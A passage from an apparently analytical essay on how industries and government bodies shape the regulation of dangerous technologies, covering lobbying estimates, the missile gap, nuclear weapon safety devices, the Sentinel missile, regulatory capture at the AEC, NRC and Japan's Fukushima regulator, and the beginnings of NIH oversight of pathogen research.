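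Both studies found that lobbying works better against a proposal than for it. In Kang's most favourable cases, spending $3 million in support of a policy raised its chances by 0.05 percentage points, while spending the same amount against it lowered them by 1.2. But her range for the effect of opposing lobbying includes zero, and the difference between the two effects disappears in another version of her model. The finding fits Baumgartner and colleagues' observation that the status quo has advantages, though neither estimate would establish it alone.

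### What a tenth of a percentage point can cost

Suppose a safety bill would cost an industry $800 million and has an 8.4% chance of passing, the average for the energy policies Kang studied. If the industry spends $300,000 on lobbying and lowers the chance to 8.3%, it saves $800,000 on average, for a profit of $500,000.

Suppose also that the bill would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $40 trillion disaster, so that its expected benefit is $40 billion. Lowering the bill's chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point then causes the public an expected loss of $40 million, over 130 times what the industry spent.

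If lobbying changed the outcome of one bill in a thousand, a researcher comparing lobbied bills with otherwise identical unlobbied ones would need more than a million of each to detect the difference reliably. Small estimated effects therefore do not show that lobbying is harmless.

The statistics do suggest that lobbying is not the main obstacle once a bill exists. This bill had a 91.6% chance of failing before the industry spent anything. The expected harm to the public from that chance of failure is about $36.6 billion, roughly 900 times the expected harm from the lobbying. Most of the blame lies with Congress if it is slow because it is busy, cautious or divided. But the bill may start with poor odds because legislators already expect the industry to fight it, in which case the industry deserves more of the blame. Neither Kang's method nor Meng and Rode's would detect that influence.

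### From common accidents to rare ones

Fisman and Wang could detect the effect of political connections because they had data on over a thousand deaths in Chinese workplaces. Catastrophes are too rare to provide similar data, and even a long period without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. Researchers can therefore study only what comes before a disaster, such as skipped inspections, exemptions and small leaks.

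The evidence on enforcement is the most likely to apply to catastrophic risks. An inspector who avoids a company because of its powerful friends does so before anyone knows whether its next failure will be small or enormous. The nuclear study is consistent with this, in an industry where a failure could be very large. However, small and large accidents do not always have the same causes. Better training for miners prevents deaths underground, but a reactor with an excellent record on workplace injuries can still have a badly designed cooling system.

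The corrections that worked in China would be much less useful against catastrophes. Politically connected companies lost their protection only after workers died, which is too late if the accident is a pandemic. The promotion rules compared deaths with a target, but deaths from catastrophes would be zero in almost every year, however careless the inspectors were. An official who let every laboratory in his province operate without air filters would probably still meet his target and be promoted.

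The evidence on legislation is harder to apply. Kang warns against extending her results to other issues or other Congresses, and most of the policies she studied involved far less money for firms than a strict limit on a major new technology would. The more a rule would cost an industry, the more it can profitably spend to stop it. A bill to restrict the most advanced AI systems would threaten some of the world's richest companies, so Waxman-Markey is a closer comparison than a typical energy provision. Meng and Rode's estimate for that bill is therefore probably more relevant than Kang's, but it is also less certain because it rests on a single vote that never took place.

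## Case history: nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a hard test for the special-interest argument because rivalry alone could explain why states build them, as in the race model. Evidence of special interests' influence therefore has to come from narrower choices, such as how many missiles to buy, how safe to make them and where to put them.

Private papers can sometimes show whether officials backed a weapon because of an interest, an honest mistake or strategy. An official who doubts a threat in a memo but backs a missile to protect a budget or a factory is serving an interest. If secret papers contain the same mistake as public speeches, the mistake was probably honest. If planners had worked out a military need before anyone lobbied for the weapon, strategy is the better explanation.

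### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first Sputnik satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Critics of President Eisenhower said he had let a "missile gap" open.

The table compares a secret February 1960 forecast with what analysts later found. The figures come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

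| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' agreed forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' disagreements roughly matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which would operate America's own land-based missiles, gave the highest forecasts for 1962 and 1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, preferred the low end of the range. But even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high, so rivalry between the services may explain why they disagreed but not why they all overestimated.

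The error had ordinary causes. In early 1960 analysts had not identified a single Soviet launch site, and the CIA had the equivalent of only ten or twelve full-time researchers on the question. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1959 that missiles were being mass-produced, a CIA paper treated the claim as fact. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) adds that the forecasters did not treat the lack of evidence for missile sites as a sign that there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed them. Around 1958 the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

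Contractors had a direct chance to exaggerate the Soviet missile threat. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, took advice from a panel that included men from Hughes Aircraft, Sylvania and Space Technology Laboratory, as well as officers from America's own missile programmes. In August 1959 the panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, because it had expected 20 to 30 Soviet missile tests since its last meeting and learned of only 15. Its new forecast was still far too high, but by making the threat look smaller the panel had acted against its members' financial interest.

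British analysts with much the same evidence made more accurate estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, but did poorly on shorter-range ones. Later in the 1960s, US forecasts instead underestimated Soviet missile construction. Errors in both directions suggest honest mistakes. The CIA's web page *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the earlier estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA has reason to judge its own record kindly, but the secret papers from the time support its assessment.

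Politicians used the gap for their own purposes. In January 1960 Senator Lyndon Johnson, who ran for president that year, chaired a hostile hearing at which Dulles had to explain why the forecast had fallen. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, later John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, said that Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, had leaked the Air Force's figures to Kennedy. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign, during which he received an intelligence briefing. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, suggests that historians compare his speeches before and after the briefing, which might show whether he kept making a claim he had reason to doubt. But whether the gap existed was still uncertain during the campaign, because satellites did not settle the matter until late 1961.

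In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. If the earlier overestimate alone had driven the American build-up, the build-up should then have shrunk, but the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the standard study of the decision, describes a bargain between the White House, the Air Force and Congress. One Air Force commander wanted 10,000 missiles, while some of Kennedy's advisers thought a few hundred would be enough. The journalist David Halberstam reported that McNamara privately agreed with the advisers and defended a figure near 1,000 as the smallest he could safely take to Congress.

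Minutes of that conversation would be strong evidence of organised pressure, but Halberstam's version is secondhand. Kennedy also had strategic reasons for a large force, including the 1961 Berlin crisis. Most likely, honest error caused the alarm, and pressure from the Air Force and its allies in Congress kept the programme large after the alarm had passed.

Eisenhower had resisted much of this pressure. In his farewell address of January 1961, he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the "military-industrial complex". He also warned that a scientific and technological elite could capture public policy. But he said in the same speech that the United States had been compelled to create a permanent arms industry, so defenders of arms spending can quote it too. He named no contractor or decision, so the address is an experienced witness's opinion and does not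 prove what happened in any particular case.

### Safety devices that arrived late

Armed forces want a nuclear weapon that always works when the president orders its use and never explodes otherwise. These aims conflict because a device meant to prevent an accident or stop a rogue officer might malfunction and block a genuine order. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes how the US services usually put readiness first.

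In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, later concluded that a single safeguard had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a standard that an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. It applied to new weapons, but thousands of old ones stayed in service. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, warned the government in writing that it should modify or retire some of the older weapons that aircraft carried, but some were still on alert bombers in 1990.

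That year the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the matter. The panel reported that better computer models had shown some accident risks to be greater than previously thought, and that most of the stockpile would need changes to meet modern standards. It also questioned the Navy's decision to give its newest submarine missile a warhead that lacked some of the available safety features. The Navy had left them out to preserve the missile's range and the number of warheads it could carry.

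All three explanations apply here. The Navy made a strategic choice to give up some safety for military performance. Honest error explains some of the early neglect, since the laboratories could not yet calculate the risks well. But it does not explain the delay after 1974, because officials had the warning in writing. Schlosser's account suggests that the services delayed because of their budgets, since they would have had to pay to make old weapons safer with money they wanted for new ones. The Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy spent much of his career trying to change their minds. Sandia had an interest too, since the modifications would bring it work. The best evidence of motive would be budget papers in which a service ranked these modifications against new purchases.

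Coded locks have a similar history. Members of Congress who toured European bases in 1960 saw American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a lone American sentry. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe. The services resisted locks elsewhere, partly because they sincerely feared the locks would fail in wartime. The Navy's submarine missiles had nothing comparable until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set its Minuteman unlocking codes to all zeros, which the Air Force denies.

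Private companies played little part in these disputes. The armed services resisted safety measures, while a government laboratory and a committee of Congress pressed for them.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found a series of near-accidents in the military's records. He argued that commands learned little from them because the people writing the reports had reason to protect their organisations. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker reassurance than it seems. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion, 10,000 times the 1968 standard, there would still have been a 72% chance that none of them caused one.

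### The Sentinel missile

The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, with the Sentinel. Northrop Grumman won the Sentinel contract in 2020 as the only bidder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force plans to buy 634 missiles, plus 25 for development and testing, to keep 400 ready in silos across five states.

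In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost of each Sentinel missile, including its share of the whole programme, had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million. An increase that large requires the Pentagon to end a programme or certify, among other things, that it is essential and that nothing cheaper would do. The Pentagon certified Sentinel that July. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*, the Pentagon put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% above the 2020 baseline, but withdrew its approval for full development until officials had restructured the programme. Defense-Aerospace's *GAO report shows Minuteman III may remain in service until 2050* puts the cost near $160 billion without the restructuring.

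Officials blame construction, not the missile. They had hoped to reuse the old silos but now plan to dig 450 new ones. Hadley (2026) reported in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that more than a quarter of these might go on land the Air Force does not yet own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, is less confident about the missile. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that several of the missile's parts had problems in ground tests, that only 4 of 15 critical technologies were mature, and that programmers had finished about 18% of the software.

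*As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) reported on December 5 that the Pentagon was close to approving full development of Sentinel again. The Air Force plans a first test launch from an above-ground pad in 2027 and one from a silo in 2030, with the first missiles ready for use in the early 2030s. It asked for $4.6 billion for Sentinel in the 2027 budget before any of these tests, and nobody had published a new total cost by early December 2026.

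#### The strategic case for and against

Supporters of land-based missiles argue that they make a surprise attack hopeless. An enemy would probably need 900 warheads to destroy the 450 hardened silos, two for each. That is well over half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START, the last US–Russian arms treaty, allowed each side. Without the silos, an attacker could hit the country's two missile-submarine bases and three main bomber bases with a handful of weapons, leaving only the submarines at sea. If an enemy learned to track those submarines, or if the submarines shared a hidden defect, the United States might have little left to retaliate with. Land-based missiles are also the quickest to launch, and their crews have secure communications. China's construction of hundreds of silos makes this protection more valuable, since the United States may have to deter two large nuclear powers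 at once.

Critics reply that missiles in fixed silos shorten the time for a decision. An enemy missile could arrive in about 30 minutes. Once officers had detected and assessed an attack, a president might have ten minutes or less to launch the silo missiles before they were destroyed. Nobody can recall or destroy the missiles after launch. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. William Perry, who sat on Dulles's 1959 panel as a Sylvania scientist and became defence secretary in the 1990s, called in 2016 for the United States to scrap its land-based missiles because they could start a war by accident.

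Supporters answer that a president need not hurry, because the submarines guarantee retaliation. But if the country can retaliate without the silo missiles, they matter mainly as targets that use up enemy warheads. The dispute therefore depends on how presidents behave under pressure. If a convincing false alarm reached a president once every 25 years, with a 1% chance each time of a mistaken launch, keeping the missiles for 50 years would carry about a 2% risk of accidental war. Scrapping them would be a mistake if it raised the chance of a deliberate attack by more than about 2 percentage points over the same period. Nobody has good evidence for either risk, so a sincere official could support Sentinel.

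#### Who wants it, and which alternatives they considered

Senators from Wyoming, Montana, North Dakota and Utah work together as the ICBM Coalition. The first three states have the missile bases, and the missile's contractors do much of their work in Utah. William Hartung, a critic of arms spending, has traced more than $1 million in contributions from these contractors to the senators over roughly a decade. That is tiny compared with $141 billion, and the senators would have reason to protect local jobs even without the contributions.

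Their influence is easier to see in the law than in the donations. In 2014 the Pentagon announced that it would remove 50 missiles from their silos to comply with New START, and it finished in 2017. But it kept the empty silos in working order after the senators had fought to prevent closures. Congress has required at least 400 missiles on alert since the defence act for 2017. The act for 2026 also requires "not fewer than 450" silos and an equal division of the missiles among the three bases, according to the Congressional Research Service. A strategist could want 450 silos to give an enemy more targets to hit. It is harder to see why deterrence would require an equal division, which each state's senators have an obvious reason to want.

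The Air Force's treatment of alternatives also deserves suspicion. In 2014 it compared a new missile with a refurbished Minuteman and chose the new one, partly because it expected lower lifetime costs and partly to maintain the industrial base. Maintaining that base has a military purpose, since a country that stops making missiles may forget how, but it is also what a contractor wants. The Air Force made its cost comparison before the 81% increase. An independent study the Pentagon commissioned in 2021 recommended a proper assessment of refurbishment. In its 2022 nuclear review, the government endorsed the new missile, Sentinel, and said that any alternative would add risk and cost.

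In January 2024 Air Force officials said they saw no "viable" way to extend the Minuteman's life for the long term. By 2025 they were studying how to operate it until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO as quoted in Defense One (2026). The two positions can be reconciled, because the Air Force could take spare parts from old missiles as new ones replaced them. But officials became more optimistic about the old missile only after the new one was late. GAO also faulted the Air Force for having no plan to manage the risks of the changeover. The general in charge replied that the report was out of date.

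Strategy is enough to explain why some land-based missiles are kept, but local and service interests better explain the fixed minimum, the equal shares and the reluctance to study a cheaper option. The military's calculation of how many missiles it needs would show how much these interests matter. If the military arrived at 400 before the senators wrote that number into law, strategy would explain more of the outcome.

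### After New START expired

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no binding limit on the two largest arsenals. The previous September, Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

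The United States had begun preparing for a larger nuclear force before the treaty ended. Congress had ordered the Air Force to plan for adding warheads to its missiles more quickly. Each Minuteman carries one warhead but can carry up to three, so the 400 deployed missiles could in principle carry another 800 warheads. In 2023 a congressional commission proposed considering several warheads on each Sentinel and putting some of the missiles on mobile launchers. The plan for 450 new silos also leaves room for 50 more missiles than the Air Force now deploys.

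Rivalry explains most of this, since the commission cited both Russia and China. But if rivalry were the only cause, Putin's offer of mutual restraint should have attracted more interest. Trump's officials may have doubted Russia's word, because Russia had barred inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, or wanted a deal that included China. Their internal advice on the offer would show whether pressure from the armed services or the states that host missiles also mattered.

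### How secrecy helps insiders

In Olson's account, citizens stay quiet because campaigning takes more effort than the gain is worth to them. With nuclear weapons, even citizens willing to make that effort may not learn what to object to. The military service that wants a weapon often assesses both the threat and the weapon's safety, and sets the rules on who may see either assessment. In Niskanen's model, a bureau chief knows more about costs than legislators do. A military service has a similar advantage, and it can also make it a crime to tell the public what it knows.

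Secrecy favours people who want to raise the alarm. A senator can leak a frightening figure, but an official who knows it is wrong may have to expose a source to correct it. Eisenhower reportedly withheld the evidence against the missile gap to protect secret flights by the U-2 spy plane. Secrecy also delays the scandals that Wilson's policy entrepreneurs need. The public did not see the Sandia engineer's assessment of the Goldsboro accident until 2013, more than fifty years after the crash.

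Some of this secrecy is necessary, because publishing the weak points of a silo or a warning system could make an attack more likely. But outsiders cannot tell necessary secrecy from secrecy that is merely convenient, because they cannot see what was withheld in either case. The public version of a GAO report on the change from Minuteman to Sentinel omits the deterrence requirements that the Pentagon considered sensitive or classified. Taxpayers can therefore learn that the law requires 400 missiles but cannot check the military reasoning for that number.

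Members of Congress can see more, but few have staff with the clearances and expertise to challenge a military service. The Drell panel made progress because its members had both and did not work for the services whose weapons they were judging. Without such reviewers, officials can sincerely underestimate a danger because everyone allowed to assess it has an interest in the result.

### The Soviet Union without contractors or elections

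The Soviet Union had no private arms companies and no competitive elections, so it shows whether the pattern depends on either. State design bureaus developed its missiles, and industrial ministries built them. Their directors could not become rich as American shareholders could, but a successful missile brought them funding, factories, honours and access to the leadership.

Soviet missile designers lobbied hard. Vladimir Chelomei hired Khrushchev's son, and Chelomei's bureau prospered until Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. By the end of the decade, Chelomei and a rival, Mikhail Yangel, were promoting competing missiles for much the same role, each with allies among the ministers and generals. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, approved both. Deploying both in large numbers looks more like a settlement between factions than a response to fear of America, which could explain one new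 missile and perhaps a second in case the first failed. Former officials interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (John Hines and colleagues, 1995) said the industry pushed more weapons on the armed forces than they had asked for.

Soviet leaders could still refuse their weapons designers, as they did when they built so few first-generation missiles. American forecasters failed to anticipate that decision, and it disappointed the bureau that had designed the missiles. Organisations whose budgets depend on a weapon and whose experts advise on whether to buy it are therefore enough to create special-interest pressure, even without profit or votes. The comparison can't show how strong the pressure would be without an enemy, since each side's weapons gave the other's designers their best argument.

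### What these histories can miss

The Air Force's 1960 forecast of Soviet missiles should be judged by what officials could have known then, including the missing launch sites and the slow pace of testing. Hindsight makes the Air Force look foolish or dishonest. But if the Soviets had mass-produced their first missile, as Khrushchev claimed, the same forecast would look prudent, and historians would ask why the Army and Navy had been so complacent.

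The choice of cases also affects how powerful organised interests appear. The missile gap, the neglected safety devices and Sentinel are famous partly because something went wrong. Other decisions, such as the 1963 test ban, would make those interests look weaker. Presidents cancelled several expensive weapons over the armed services' objections, and the US stockpile fell from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 by 2023, although arms companies and missile-state senators were active throughout.

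Missing records may bias the result in either direction. The CIA released its internal history of the missile gap only in 2011, with passages still blacked out. Most of the Soviet record remains closed, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews in which designers and generals blame one another. Most of the papers that would explain the Sentinel missile are still secret, and the Air Force expects to keep it in service until 2075.

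## Case histories: regulators that promote what they regulate

Civilian agencies can have the same conflict of interest as an air force that judges the safety of its own bombs. Some have a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to regulate its safety. When an official in such an agency finds a serious danger, the finding hinders the agency's own programme. Governments gave the two duties to separate agencies for nuclear power, but the United States has only partly separated them for research on dangerous pathogens.

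### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the nuclear weapons programme. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to encourage them and to license their reactors, partly because American leaders wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in civilian uses of the atom. Utilities were wary of the cost and the danger, so the AEC paid for research and waived charges for fuel. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped the companies' liability for accidents.

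The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) duty to promote nuclear power conflicted with its duty to regulate it in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build the Fermi fast reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety advisers reported that it did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC issued a construction permit anyway and kept the panel's report from the public. Congress responded by requiring the panel to publish its reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

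The dispute over emergency cooling did the most to discredit the AEC. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water drained away, the fuel could start to melt within minutes unless an emergency system flooded it again. In the 1960s manufacturers were selling reactors several times larger than any they had operated. An AEC task force accepted in 1967 that a molten core might break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

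In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's Idaho site tested a small model of a reactor that used electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Most of the emergency cooling water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971, including a 2,300°F limit on the temperature of the metal casing around the fuel, and went on licensing reactors.

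Opponents of individual plants raised the tests at one local hearing after another, so in January 1972 the AEC opened a single national hearing. It took 125 days and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford led the case for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. The group cross-examined the AEC's staff and used internal documents to show that some of the AEC's own experts doubted the rules. Researchers from the AEC's laboratories testified that the computer models behind the rules were unreliable. That September, the reporter Robert Gillette described in *Science* laboratory staff who believed that headquarters was discouraging them from voicing such doubts.

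Milton Shaw ran the AEC's safety research on ordinary reactors and also its highest-priority project, a new kind of reactor called the fast breeder. He thought ordinary reactors were a mature technology whose manufacturers should pay for further research. He may have been sincere, and he needed no lobbyist to encourage him. But this meant that an official with a programme to promote was deciding how much the regulators would learn about the dangers of reactors they were already licensing.

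The AEC tightened its rules in December 1973, lowering the limit to 2,200°F and requiring more cautious calculations. In late 1978 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The AEC was probably right that the system would work, but it had little evidence for this in 1971, partly because it had let the reactor test fall years behind schedule.

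The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled licensing and safety, while research, promotion and weapons went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Critics of nuclear power had demanded the split, while the White House supported it because it wanted a single agency for energy research after the 1973 oil embargo.

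After the split, the NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC. Many of the largest changes, including better operator training and stricter emergency planning, came after the accident.

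Congress could also put pressure on the NRC. Senator Pete Domenici, a supporter of nuclear power, later wrote that in 1998 he had threatened to cut the agency's budget by a third unless it changed its approach. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, and the NRC had by then had no duty to promote nuclear power for 27 years. Gordon and Hafer's finding that the NRC inspected politically active companies less also dates from after the split.

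### Fukushima and the Japanese parliament's inquiry

In Japan, the separation between nuclear promotion and safety regulation was mostly formal. Its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad. Officials moved between the ministry's promotional offices and NISA. Japan had nevertheless joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires governments to ensure effective separation between regulators and promoters.

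On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of its backup generators. Fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the country's science council. After interviewing 1,167 people, the commission reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

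The table lists the main precautions that regulators and TEPCO had put off. Most of it comes from the commission's report, and the tsunami calculation also appears in other official inquiries.

| Precaution | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening against earthquakes | New guidelines in 2006 called for a reassessment of every plant | TEPCO put off its final report until 2016 and had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors |
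| Tsunami defences | NISA and TEPCO knew by 2006 that a tsunami reaching the plant could cut all power; TEPCO calculated a possible height of 15.7 metres in 2008 | TEPCO asked engineers for further study, and NISA did not order any work |
| Preparing for a long power failure | A government safety panel considered the danger in the early 1990s | The panel asked utilities to draft the reasons for not requiring precautions |
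| Emergency equipment of the kind US plants added after the September 2001 attacks | NISA had learned about the US measures | NISA did not pass them on to the utilities |

According to the commission, the power companies feared that stricter rules would force them to shut reactors down and help people suing them. They lobbied through their trade association, and regulators relied on them for technical knowledge. The commission concluded that the companies in effect controlled the regulator. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of intent, and the request that utilities write the case against stricter rules provides much of that evidence.

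Better regulation might not have prevented the disaster. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state did not have to compensate evacuees. Most judges thought that a sea wall designed from the 2008 calculation would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was much larger and came from other directions too. One judge dissented, arguing that the government could also have required TEPCO to waterproof vital equipment. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and had the same regulator, survived because its owner had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea. TEPCO's own decisions therefore mattered as well as NISA's weakness.

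In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Most of its first staff came from NISA, but a new rule restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority set tougher standards for earthquakes, tsunamis and severe accidents, and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones. Of the 54 reactors Japan had before the Fukushima disaster, 14 were back in service by the end of 2024. That November the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because there might be an active fault beneath it.

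The economy ministry has since regained some influence. After the disaster, parliament had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In 2023 it let them run longer by no longer counting years spent shut down for safety reviews, and it moved the power to grant extensions to the economy ministry. The authority still inspects ageing reactors. Its members approved their part of the change four to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that it did not improve safety.

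### The cost of a cautious regulator

Supporters of nuclear power often complain that separate regulators have become too strict. A regulator is blamed for a reactor accident but not for the coal smoke deaths that a new reactor would have prevented, so it has reason to demand too much. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with about 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

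Suppose a large reactor would produce 8 terawatt-hours a year, and regulators delay it by a year to make it safer. If the extra work cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, it saves 30 lives on average over 60 years of operation. Supplying the electricity from coal plants during the delay would kill about 200 people. Supplying it from gas plants would kill about 24, so the delay would be barely worthwhile. Whether a regulator is too cautious therefore depends partly on which plants would run in the reactor's place, and a safety agency has little reason to consider that.

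The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that Japan's reactor shutdowns caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less. But some of the reactors might have been unsafe to run, and the government could have subsidised heating.

The American record is harder to interpret. According to President Trump's May 2025 executive order on the NRC, utilities completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. The NRC's reviews are slow, and it charges applicants by the hour for its staff's time. But orders for reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Later, cheap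 gas made reactors less attractive.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Before Trump's order, Congress had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Trump's order went much further. It called for quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, and set a November 2026 deadline for the agency to rewrite its rules. It also directed the commissioners to weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security alongside safety, which comes close to restoring the promotional duty that Congress took away in 1974.

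The order also set up a fast route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has tested. For these, the NRC may examine only risks that arise from the new use, not those the other departments have already addressed. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so a promoter's safety judgement can now bind the regulator. E&E News reported in July 2025 that an official from the White House's cost-cutting team had told NRC leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Department of Energy had loosened its own reactor safety rules and shared the new rules with the companies concerned but not with the public.

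President Trump has also increased his control over the commissioners. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause. A commissioner who expects to lose her job for rejecting a reactor has a stronger motive to approve it than any AEC official had, because the AEC's conflict of interest was mostly about programmes and budgets.

Faster reviews aren't necessarily worse. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the planned 27. They had started before the order, which suggests that the agency could speed up without it. The administration also cites rivalry with China and Russia, which build and export more reactors, and rising demand for electricity from data centres. These reasons concern the public interest, although reactor developers and technology companies benefit too. If the NRC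 refused to license a design that the Department of Energy had approved, that would be good evidence that it can still act independently.

### How NIH came to oversee the research it funds

Congress gave the AEC its two duties in a single law, while the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acquired a similar combination gradually. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), it also introduced the country's basic biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago.

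Those guidelines grew out of a meeting at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Molecular biologists had voluntarily put off some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms until they could agree on precautions. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that about 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare. She asks whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter rules from outside. In 1977 many scientists lobbied against Senator Edward Kennedy's bill to create an independent commission for this research, and the bill failed. But the biologists had also paused their own work before anyone was harmed, which a purely self-interested group would have had little reason to do.

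NIH's role in research on potential weapons grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, and Congress raised the agency's biodefence budget to about $1.5 billion by 2003. The work had to be defensive because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Officials also feared bird flu would start to spread between people. Some of the projects they funded were gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such research is harmless. The controversy is about the small part that could make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly.

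### From the bird-flu dispute to the 2014 pause

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. More than half the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though mild cases may have gone uncounted. NIH had approved the projects without a special review of whether the benefits justified the danger.

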